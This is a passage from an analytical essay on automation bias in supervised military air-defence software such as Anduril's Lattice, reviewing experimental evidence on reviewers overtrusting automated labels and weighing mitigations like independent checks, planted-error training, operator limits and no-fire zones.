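| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| One reviewer | 10 (1%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Two reviewers | 5 (0.5%) | About 16 (1.6%) |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. Two people with the same training who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things, so the real number in the right-hand column could stay close to 18.

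Reviewers can also introduce errors. If one reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct labels, that adds about ten errors, which cancels the benefit of the review when errors are independent. When errors are built into the display, about 28 labels end up wrong, more than the software would have produced alone.

Skitka directly tested whether adding a second person reduces errors, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The second student was also doing arithmetic, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so a dedicated checker might have done better. But the pairs had accurate gauges to check, and a second reviewer of a merged track has nothing comparable.

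The second person would be more useful with different evidence from the first. One officer could decide what the camera picture shows without seeing the label, and then compare answers. The matching reports that reassured the Patriot command post were a weaker check because both came from the same type of radar. Because an independent judgment takes time, it would probably have to happen while the first operator was still checking in the 15-second decision window from the earlier example.

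### What might help

An operator needs to see the separate sensor reports to discover that the software has merged them wrongly, but seeing them isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, although they all had the original image in front of them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, in order to build the radiologists' trust, but people come to trust good software in the same way.

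A warning that two sensors disagree might work better than the raw data because it gives the operator a reason to look, but none of these experiments tested such a warning. More information can also harm performance. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, operators performed worst with a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them, because they tried to optimise the whole schedule and were overwhelmed.

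Lattice's public entity record can link a track to the sensors following it, but Anduril's public material doesn't describe a warning when those sensors disagree.

The operator could also have to judge the picture before the label appears. Holbrook and colleagues suggest something similar and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which forcing people to think reduced overtrust. Yet their participants answered before the robot gave its answer and still changed most of the answers it disputed. The West Point cadets also answered first but changed few of their answers, most likely because they could still check the aircraft against a guide. Answering first therefore probably helps most when the evidence stays on the screen.

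Trained people seem to use information about reliability. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate, so the cadets were trusting a description, and a badly calibrated confidence score would mislead them in the same way. Lattice's public record has no confidence score for the disposition, where an operator deciding whether to shoot would need one most.

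In the experiment with pairs, Skitka also varied the training. Students who learned about commission and omission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but their omission errors didn't fall. Telling students they must verify each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message.

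That training only explained the errors. Practice with planted errors could do more, because crews would see what a merged track or a false missile looks like. Some indirect evidence supports this. Students who thought the aid gave bad instructions more often were less likely to follow the bad ones, though perhaps only because students who caught bad instructions knew there were more of them. The share of errors in training also matters, because a crew that trains with one wrong label in five may reject too many correct ones in service, where one in a thousand might be wrong.

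CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users, but warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots. Anduril gives developers test environments with notional data, so it seems technically possible to plant errors in Lattice for operators to catch, but the company's public material doesn't describe doing so.

The capacity estimates support limiting the number of machines per operator, especially since they fall even under management by exception. Such a limit would require more operators, whom a small base may not have. The number of machines is a crude measure of workload, because 12 drones on a quiet patrol may need less attention than one launcher facing 20 attackers. A limit on decisions per minute would address the problem more directly. Anduril's public documentation doesn't appear to set either limit, and the company advertises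 that one operator can supervise several squadrons of Roadrunners.

**No-fire zones** work even if the operator notices nothing. If the launcher can't fire into the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return, a false hostile label there does much less harm. This protection still depends on the track's position being right and on pilots staying inside the corridor, and an attacker who discovers the corridor can fly down it. Lattice's public schema includes control zones and areas that searching drones must avoid, but doesn't describe a zone that blocks every connected weapon.

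Operators might not be more careful just because they know someone will review logs of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

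A better reason to keep logs is that pilots in the same experiment tended to remember seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. An operator could therefore honestly tell investigators that the camera showed a missile when it did not. Lattice records tasks and overrides, but Anduril's public material doesn't describe any recording of the operator's screen.

### The case that automation reduces errors

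Supervised software has to be compared with what people would do without it. The exhausted crew at Tower 22 never assessed the drone that killed three soldiers, and the sailors on the USS *Gettysburg* fired at friendly jets that their system had listed only as unknown.

The flight experiment supports this argument more than its reputation suggests. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and students without it to 83.7, so the aid cut total errors by nearly a third. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 1999 paper that people without the aid did better, which was true on the six events that the aid missed.

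There is less evidence about tired operators. In the sonar study, participants using the software found 79% of targets when rested and 78% after a night without sleep. The software may not be why performance held steady, because nobody did the task without it when tired, and rested participants did no better with it than without it. Lack of sleep also made participants' confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right, which is a problem if operators are supposed to know when to ask for a second look.

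Better software can reduce total errors even if supervision gets worse. In the illustrative example, the software gets 2% of tracks wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, leaving 1% of tracks wrong. If the software's error rate falls to 0.5% and the reviewer becomes so complacent that he or she catches only a tenth of the errors, 0.45% of tracks remain wrong, less than half as many as before.

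This argument is weak because it counts all errors equally. Missing a surveillance drone is much less serious than shooting down a helicopter, and in the experiment with armed drones, the most automated system scored well but destroyed more friendly targets. A bad classification rule can also produce the same mistake at every base that installs the update, whereas a tired crew endangers one base.

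Operators can also do more than catch errors. Cummings, How and colleagues had people guide automated planners for a team of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. The planners were fast but handled unexpected events badly, and human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%. Setting goals and dealing with surprises is a more promising job for an operator than checking red icons every three seconds, although someone still has to prevent mistaken shots.

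Researchers could test the case for automation in Lattice by giving tired crews the same tracks with and without the software. They would need to count attacks on friendly aircraft separately from missed attackers.
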